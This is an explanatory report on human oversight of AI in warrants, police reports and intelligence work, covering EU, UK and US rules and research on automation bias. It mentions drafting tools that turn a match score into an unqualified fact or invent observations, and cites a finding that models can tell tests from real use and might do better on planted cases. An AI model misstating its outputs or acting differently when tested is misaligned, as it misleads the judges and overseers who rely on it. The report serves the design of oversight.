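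A separate rule covers what the Act calls *post-remote* identification, in which police search for a face in recorded footage instead of scanning a crowd live. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the result. They must document each use in the case file, and each search must be linked to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. When they search for a particular suspect, they must also get permission, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or another authority whose decision is binding.

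Police do not need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect if objective facts directly link that person to the crime. A search on a still from a shop's security camera would often qualify. Face searches also gave police their first suspect in the cases of Williams and Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman arrested over bank fraud in North Dakota. In cases like theirs, the Act's main protection would be its ban on acting solely on the match.

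That ban would probably have stopped Lipps's arrest if, as she alleges, police had no other evidence. Williams's case is less clear, because police could argue that the photo line-up was a second piece of evidence. Detroit's settlement with Williams expressly rules out that argument, but the Act does not.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the official text, amends Article 2 but leaves that exclusion unchanged. The GDPR and the police directive also exclude national security, which EU treaties leave to member states. An intelligence service remains subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but not to the EU's tests of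 whether a person meaningfully reviewed what they signed.

The word "exclusively" is an important limit. If an intelligence service lends its matching software to police for burglary cases, that use comes within the Act. The limit is harder to enforce when the service runs the search itself and sends a detective only a name. The detective's decisions are still covered, but the system that produced the name may not be. The referrals that most need checking are therefore the least likely to include the information a reviewer would need.

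Other gaps affect ordinary crime. The Act's introductory notes exclude financial intelligence units from the high-risk policing category when they carry out administrative analysis under money-laundering law. If Ellen Brandt, the invented machinery dealer, lived in Germany, the oversight rules might therefore not cover the software that moved her bank's report up the queue. A system that doesn't profile people can also avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A program that polished an officer's finished affidavit might qualify for this exemption, but one that helped a judge assess the facts probably would not.

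Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Like the data protection rules, the ban depends on the word "solely", so an agency could claim to comply if it also relied on one fact of doubtful value.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

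The high-risk rules were due to apply to policing and border systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. It has been in force since 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including crime prediction based solely on profiling |
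| 2 December 2027 | Oversight rules for high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control and the courts |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large border and police databases |

Systems already in use when the rules begin have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, that the delay encourages companies to release risky systems early. For police forces and border agencies, the exemption is temporary but could last more than two and a half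 years.

The standards are meant to turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into technical requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns how companies manage quality. Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped the standards would refer to current research on automation bias.

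The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support AI understanding among employees who use it, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, but does not apply until December 2027. Until then, older privacy law protects an EU police officer who reviews AI recommendations more strongly than the AI Act does.

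### Britain's intelligence oversight

The AI Act does not bind British authorities. Their intelligence services have a separate data protection regime, which also restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people. However, it allows such decisions when the law requires or authorises them, and it has a broad exemption for national security. The double lock is a stronger safeguard for the most intrusive warrants.

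In March 2025, IPCO said it wanted to know whether AI changes how many people authorities can investigate and how far they intrude on privacy. This includes *collateral intrusion*, which affects people who are not the target, such as a suspect's family. If a program reads every message on a seized phone, officers might see fewer relatives' messages than if they searched the phone themselves, or the program might find reasons to investigate some of those relatives. Its inspectors are using these questions to gather information from the authorities they visit.

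In April 2025 IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of independent experts, published *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*. IPCO's web page *Technology Advisory Panel* describes the aid as a structured way to check that an AI model is the right tool for its task, and states that the panel's advice is not IPCO's policy or regulatory position. An authority would not break the law merely by ignoring the aid, but a commissioner could ask why it had done so.

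Asking whether a model is the right tool can raise an issue that a warrant application might otherwise miss. For example, a minister may approve access to a large dataset because each search seems modest, without realising that software will run thousands of searches a day. The answer helps the person signing the warrant only if the application includes it, and an advisory document cannot require that.

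### American federal rules

No US federal statute sets a general standard for how closely a person must review an AI recommendation before a warrant, referral or listing. The Spokesman-Review reported in July 2026 that the country had no consistent national framework for AI in policing. Older law still applies, including the probable cause standard and the rule in *Morgan* that the official who decides must consider the evidence.

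The main rule for civilian federal agencies is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had until April 2026 to comply. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. A person harmed by a breach generally can't enforce the memorandum in court.

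It applies only when an output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. In Brandt's case, an agency could describe the 0.87 match as only a lead, since an analyst, an agent and a judge all acted after it. But the affidavit's most important phrase came from that match. If the definition covers only software used in the final step, it will exclude software that determines what reaches that step.

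The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. The Biden administration published a framework for those in October 2024. It counted classifying someone as a suspected terrorist as a high-impact use if the classification could affect that person's liberty or rights, and it required human oversight and clear accountability. It also barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they gave readers sufficient warning. This rule would be relevant to the CIA report that Semafor described as produced without human involvement.

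The framework is an uncertain guide to what agencies must do in late 2026. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the framework and told officials to review, and where necessary rescind, actions taken under that order. A president can also change such a policy without publishing the new version. Intelligence analysts have a more durable standard, a 2015 directive that requires them to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. The directive predates language models, but an analyst who turned a match score into an unqualified assertion would breach it.

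Outside scrutiny has weakened as well. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, urged the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to find out how often human reviewers in intelligence agencies override automated outputs, and whether anyone meaningfully reviews an output before a decision. The answers would help identify cases where officials sign off without real review. But in January 2025 the board lost the quorum it needs for much of its work when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

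### California and Utah on police reports

States have acted first on the drafting of police reports. Utah's 2025 law requires police forces to have a policy on generative AI. Any report written wholly or partly by AI must include a disclosure, and its author must certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy. This establishes who is responsible, but an officer could sign the certificate without checking the report carefully.

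California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The force must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program used. A defence lawyer can compare the two versions to see whether the officer changed anything. Keeping both would also make it much easier to identify an officer who regularly left planted errors or invented details in place.

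These safeguards would answer most of Commissioner Daniel Fenzel's objection in Arizona that he could not tell which allegations came from the trooper and which from the software. Somebody would still have to watch the recording to find what both the officer and the software had left out. Neither law requires a judge to look at the draft before signing a warrant.

### Limits written into a contract

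A supplier can try to set its own limits where the law sets few. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the model be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

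Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February 2026 to agree, but the company refused. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. After the deadline, Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign threats. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

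The Pentagon made a serious argument that a supplier able to veto lawful operations would have power that nobody had given it. Elected governments, unlike private companies, answer to voters for how they use force and surveillance. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible, such as assembling scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of someone's life. Limiting use to "any lawful purpose" is reassuring only where the law restricts what can be done.

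Even if Anthropic had won the negotiations, its terms would have been a poor substitute for a rule on the people who sign. They would not have required anyone to read a file before approving a listing. A person wrongly listed could not have enforced them, and the company might never have learned about a breach on a classified network. The government could also buy from a competitor with different terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

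### Which agencies the rules reach

Police face the most rules, although many apply only to particular tools or take effect in 2027. Border agencies come under much of the same law. Intelligence services face the fewest public rules on AI, even though the people they investigate are the least likely to discover a mistake.

| Rule | Police | Border agencies | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
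| EU limits on solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | None for national security work |
| EU AI Act: oversight of high-risk systems | From December 2027; older systems by August 2030 | The same, but some EU databases have until the end of 2030 | None for systems used exclusively for national security |
| EU AI Act: two people verify a biometric match | From December 2027, unless a law finds it disproportionate | The same | None for systems used exclusively for national security |
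| UK rules on meaningful human involvement | Yes, but police can delay the review | Yes | A separate regime with broad exemptions |
| UK double lock | For the most intrusive powers | Only where they use those powers | For the most intrusive powers |
| UK proportionality aid | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| US budget office memorandum | Federal agencies only | Yes, for high-impact uses | None for national security systems |
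| US national security framework of 2024 | Only for national security systems | Only for national security systems | Current force uncertain |
| California and Utah laws on AI-written reports | Police in those states | None for federal agencies | None |

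## What must the signer do, and answer for?

Rules on human oversight mostly describe qualities a signer should have, such as competence, training and freedom to disagree, and rarely specify what the signer should do with the document. Someone checking a signature a year later would need to know which acts to look for. For most warrants, referrals and listings there are six, and each can leave a record.

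| What the signer does | What somebody can check later |
|---|---|
| Finds out which parts came from AI | Labels in the application, and the first AI draft |
| Opens the evidence behind each decisive claim | A log of the documents the signer opened |
| Looks for evidence against | The signer's questions and the answers |
| Applies the legal standard personally | A sentence that connects the facts to the standard |
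| Writes the reasons | A note of what would have changed the decision |
| Refuses or narrows the request where necessary | Refused and amended drafts |

### A second look at Ellen Brandt's affidavit

The judge who signed the warrant for Ellen Brandt's house had nine orderly pages and no obvious reason to distrust them. *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, a bench card from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC), is meant for that situation. Bench cards are short guides that judges use at work. This one covers the reliability, sufficiency and source of the information in an application, and calls for closer scrutiny where AI tools are involved. It is also meant for police and prosecutors, so they can prepare answers before they apply. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* introduces companion cards for trials, which suggest questions about where evidence came from.

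A careful judge would first ask the agent which sentences in the affidavit software wrote and which depend on a software match. The agent would have to say that a drafting tool wrote most of the affidavit.

Checking every sentence would take hours, but few claims are decisive, meaning that the application would fail without them. A signer can find these by crossing out one claim at a time and seeing whether the rest is still enough. The case against Brandt is unchanged without the agent's career history, but almost nothing is left of it once the words "a known procurement agent" are crossed out.

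The judge should therefore ask who knows this about the dealer, and how. Federal rules let a judge question the agent under oath. The judge shouldn't look for the answer alone, since the town justice in *Lo-Ji Sales* lost his neutrality by joining the investigation. The agent would have to phone the analyst, who could open the match record and find the score of 0.87 and the four other men.

The score measures how similar two names are, not how likely they are to belong to the same man. Five men with equally similar names could all score 0.87, and at most one of them could be the dealer.

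A signer looking for contrary evidence must ask a specific question. An agent can easily answer no to "Is there anything else I should know?" It is harder to answer "nothing" if the judge asks what in Brandt's bank records suggests an ordinary purchase. The agency had already subpoenaed those records, which probably included the wire form and its note about a gearbox.

The judge must then decide whether the remaining facts are enough. In Brandt's case they fall short of probable cause, and a narrower warrant wouldn't help, because it also requires probable cause. If the agent returned with shipping records that identified the dealer as the suspect, the judge could limit the search to dealings with him instead of letting agents take every computer.

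A hurried judge would fail at the first question by not asking where the phrase came from, and so would have no reason to open the match record. The hurried agent corrected two dates, which were easy to check, but left the claim that mattered as it was. The easiest check came earlier. The bank's compliance officer could have opened the wire form in under a minute, and there might then have been no referral.

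Judges in England and Wales already have similar guidance. They remain personally responsible for material in their name and must review the evidence directly, using AI only as a secondary aid (UK Human Rights Blog, *The latest judicial guidance on AI*, 2025).

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper about people who delegate work to AI systems, offers a test that also suits the written reasons for a warrant. Each important decision should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, because otherwise an outsider can't tell it from a rubber stamp. Brandt's judge might have written, "I rely on the statement that the dealer is a known procurement agent and would refuse without it." Anyone who later discovered the other four names would then know that the warrant should not have been issued.

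A signer could invent such a condition, or have a language model write one. Lumbroso answers that an invented condition can at least fail a check. Utah required judges to give reasons only when they refused an application, which made approval the easier choice. Requiring one sentence for each approval would reduce that difference in effort.

### Making people think first

People who see a recommendation first tend to start from it, so one remedy is to make them think before they see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such measures, called *cognitive forcing functions*, to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to pause or name another possible illness before settling on a diagnosis.

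In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. In some rounds participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, while in others they first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

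| | No AI | AI advice at once, with explanation | AI advice after a forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. The three versions did not differ significantly. But participants still followed bad advice nearly half the time, and they did much worse on those questions than people who worked without AI.

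The overall score hardly changed, so participants' gain on bad advice must have come with a loss on good advice. The published averages imply that participants were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% when its advice appeared immediately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing measures reduce reliance on correct advice. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for search warrants, since delaying a search by doubting good advice does less harm than sending police into the wrong house by accepting bad advice.

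Participants found the versions with forced steps more complex. Those who trusted and liked a version more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An agency that buys whichever software its staff prefer could therefore choose the one that catches the fewest mistakes. Too much friction can also tire people and make their work worse.

Giving staff more control over a tool may not stop them from relying on it too much. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on measures against anchoring, cites research in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate. An analyst who sets her own match threshold might also trust the matches more.

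The evidence is weaker outside simple tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because committing to an answer makes people defend it.

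To decide before seeing the AI's output, a signer also needs other evidence to decide from. An analyst can compare birth dates and addresses before she sees a match score, but a judge who has only an AI-drafted affidavit can't do the same. The agent seeking the warrant can, and he could write down the grounds for the search in three lines before opening the drafting tool. If the finished affidavit makes a stronger case than those three lines, he should find out why.

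### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations meant to help a signer often make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. In its five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with AI help. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze.

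Lumbroso cites research on language models that similarly found that explanations made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

A drafting tool could therefore link every factual sentence to its source document. Clicking on "a known procurement agent" would open the match record, which takes seconds to read. A machine-written paragraph on why the match was significant might only have reassured the judge. But links, like the FBI's Woods files, can't show what an affidavit leaves out.

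### Planted errors, shorter queues and second signers

Research on visual search offers some support for planted errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that volunteers often missed rare targets, but missed fewer after short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that it did so.

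Nobody appears to have tested judges with planted faulty applications, though judges would probably benefit from the feedback. The fault should be harder to spot than Draft One's absurd alibi. For example, the affidavit could omit an innocent explanation that is in the file. Planted applications would take up some reading time, and a judge who suspected a test might hesitate over a real emergency.

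Caseload limits may matter more than any screen design. Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read abdominal scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was small, but it changed only the speed at which trained people did familiar work.

Spending more time on each warrant might add less to judges' workload than expected. If the six acts took 12 minutes on average, Utah's 37 applications a day in 2019 would have needed about seven and a half hours of judges' time across the whole state, instead of roughly two. The increase is less than one judge's working day, although somebody would have to be available at night.

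A second signer costs more and helps only if they judge independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, lists second opinions among the measures with a positive influence. But when Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) repeated their flying task with two-person crews, the crews followed wrong advice and missed unreported events as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported events.

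If 50 unsound applications reach a signer who catches 60% of them, 20 get through. An equally good second signer who works independently would catch 12 of those, but one who trusts the first signature would catch none. Second signers should therefore record their own view before they see the first signer's decision. Courts could use second signers only for the most serious warrants and a random sample of the rest.

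### Why an override rate proves little

An agency may want to count how often its signers overrule the software, to prove that they think for themselves. For example, three officials might each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Official | Wrong recommendations overruled | Right recommendations overruled | Override rate | Mistakes in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
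| Careful | 80 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The careful and random officials have the same override rate, but the random official makes more than four times as many mistakes as the careful one and does worse than the passive official, who approves everything. An agency that set a 10% override target would reward the careful and random officials equally.

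Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that people tend to override algorithms in ways that do more harm than good. Like the European Data Protection Supervisor, he argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides.

An override log is more useful if it includes reasons and a sample of cases that someone has independently rechecked. Judges in Virginia treated offenders with the same risk score differently by race, and Lumbroso notes that the state did not require them to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Economists found the pattern only later, when they analysed thousands of cases. Agencies should also ask for reasons when staff agree with the software, as well as when they override it. Green describes a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania that requires a written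 justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which could make agreeing with the software the easier choice.

### Should the agency use the tool at all?

Every measure so far assumes that the agency's tool is worth supervising. Green disputes this. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight and found little evidence that people could do what the documents asked of them. He argues that these rules are worse than ineffective, because the promise of a human check makes a bad tool look acceptable and shifts blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it.

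Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

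Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would publish a report explaining why the decision is suitable for software. Software should have a smaller role in decisions that depend more on individual judgement, and it must be more reliable when the stakes are higher. The report would also need evidence that people can supervise the tool, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. An elected body or a public process would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

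Before introducing the name-matching software used in Brandt's case, the agency would have had to test it on old cases with known answers. The agency could have shown half the analysts only the best match and the other half all five. It would probably have learned, before anyone searched a house, that showing only the best match was dangerous.

Secrecy is the main obstacle in intelligence work. An agency can't publish a full account of how it finds suspects, so a judicial commissioner or a parliamentary committee with security clearance would have to review the plan instead. That is a weaker check because the people affected can't object. Another difficulty is that a demand for proof favours existing practice, which nobody had to justify, even though some Utah judges approved warrants in under a minute without AI.

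Green's pessimism about human reviewers may also be somewhat out of date. Law students in the Los Angeles experiment checked debt cases faster and more accurately with an AI tool than without one. Although this result weakens his prediction, it supports his procedure, because the experiment is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. He also wants a complete ban on police facial recognition, however accurate it becomes. Better signers wouldn't resolve that objection, because it is about surveillance.

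### A machine that argues against the application

AI could also help the signer look for evidence against an application. A second model would read the affidavit and the file behind it, then list unsupported claims, missing facts and innocent explanations. The signer would see these objections, each linked to a page in the file, before deciding.

Which documents the model can read matters more than how capable it is. With only Brandt's nine pages, it could raise the same question as a careful judge, namely who knew the dealer to be a procurement agent. With the match record and the bank documents, it could find the four other names and the note about the gearbox. If police choose which documents it receives, it will miss the same things as every other reader.

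Research on AI critics is encouraging but indirect. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The models could quote from the story, but the human judges couldn't read it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. Warrant judges also lack the full file, but there is no answer key for their decisions, and sometimes both sides' accounts are incomplete.

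Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. Newer models would probably catch more real bugs.

False objections would waste a judge's time and might lead judges to ignore real ones. A report with no objections could be more dangerous, because the judge may stop looking for problems. Police could run their drafts through the same program until it produced no objections, which would improve some applications but only make others look better. A court should therefore control the program, and preferably use a different model from the one that wrote the draft, since two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

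To test whether such a program helps, a court could randomly assign applications to judges with and without it, giving both groups the same amount of time. Experienced judges who had the full file but didn't know the outcome would then decide which applications were sound. The court should count sound applications refused as well as unsound ones approved. It should also report separately how many faults judges caught that the program had missed, to check whether judges were still reading the applications.

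Such a trial would have to be fairly large. The Los Angeles experiment had only 11 reviews with a serious defect in each group, too few to detect anything but a huge effect. A trial would need about 82 unsound applications in each group to reliably detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share caught. If 5% of applications were unsound, that would mean about 3,300 applications in total, or roughly three months' worth in Utah.

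Planted applications would speed up the trial if they looked real. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models can tell tests from real use more often than before. A program that recognised the planted cases might do better on them than on ordinary ones.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision made with AI goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the person closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

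One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. They got it wrong and shut off the pumps that might have prevented the damage. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage that helped start the accident. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission criticised the control room's design, but concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

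Brandt's analyst was in a similar position, with a screen that showed only one of five names. The comparison is imperfect, because the operators had alarms sounding around them and the analyst could have run another search.

Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The case suggests investigating the system before naming a culprit.

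Her argument concerns public blame, not legal liability. Police officers and analysts are more exposed to such blame than American magistrates, who seldom attract it. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, according to Green, the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, but blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

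The detective was partly a scapegoat but was also at fault. If Williams's account is right, the detective chose not to tell the magistrate how weak the evidence was, and no software required that. The chief was also responsible for adopting a tool that was usually wrong.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes how social workers who use predictive software can be blamed whatever they do. They can be accused of ignoring the data if they overrule a warning and a child is hurt, or of enforcing the bias if they follow biased advice. Chiodo and colleagues also warn against making scapegoats of human reviewers, because many failures are outside the reviewers' control.

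### The case for a named signer

A strong argument for holding the signer responsible anyway is that many people contribute to a decision made with software, and each can blame someone else. Investigators can start by questioning a named signer, who can lead them to the others. Police Professional similarly argues that responsibility for police evidence should rest with "someone who can account for where it came from".

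Responsibility can also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flying task made fewer automation-bias errors when told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants were students in a laboratory, but the result is a reason not to excuse every signer who relied on poor software. If signers faced no consequences, they would have less reason to look closely, and agencies would have less reason to buy better tools.

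Elish's warning and the case for a named signer are compatible if signers answer only for what they could control. A signer deserves blame for not reading the file if they had it, had time to read it and had the authority to refuse. If they were given 200 cases and a screen with a single name, they deserve much less blame, and the people who designed the job deserve more.

| Who | What they should answer for | What went wrong in Brandt's case |
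|---|---|---|
| Signer | Reading, asking questions, applying the law and giving reasons | The agent swore to a phrase he hadn't checked, and the judge didn't ask about it |
| Supervisor | Time, training and support for people who refuse | The compliance officer's queue discouraged her from opening the wire form |
| Agency | Choosing the tool, its settings and what reaches the signer | The analyst saw only the best match |
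| Supplier | Honest error rates, warnings about known faults and good records | The drafting tool turned a score into a fact without warning |

These responsibilities overlap, and one person's fault doesn't cancel another's. An agent who swore to something he didn't know is still at fault, even if the agency gave him a badly designed screen.

American negligence law offers one way to decide who should have prevented a mistake. Htin uses Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose one name match in 10,000 leads to a wrongful search costing its victim $50,000. The expected loss is then $5 per match. Showing four more names costs about 67 cents if it takes an analyst 40 seconds at $60 an hour. The supplier or the agency should therefore have shown the other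 names, since a judge could have discovered them only by holding up the case.

The formula can guide judgments about who ought to answer for a harm, but it doesn't predict who would lose in court, where immunity protects many officials. It also works badly for harms that are hard to value in money, such as the fear of an armed search.

Htin proposes separate duties for the organisation that uses an AI system and the company that develops it. The organisation must design the job so that a person can do it, and train staff on how the system fails as well as how it works. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This would help victims who can't inspect the software, but a developer's compliance file could become a formality, like a signature on an unread document.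 Courts would need to ask whether the standard covered the fault that caused the harm.

Both would also have to report serious failures and near misses to a shared database. Police in one city could then learn that a drafting tool had invented observations in another. The supplier could no longer treat each case as one careless officer's mistake.

Signers need a way to pass responsibility upwards before anything goes wrong. A compliance officer with too many alerts, or a judge with too many applications, should be able to record that they lacked time for a proper review and decline to sign. The supervisor would then have to find more time, find another signer or explain in writing why the case could not wait. A signer who says nothing and signs anyway remains responsible for the decision.
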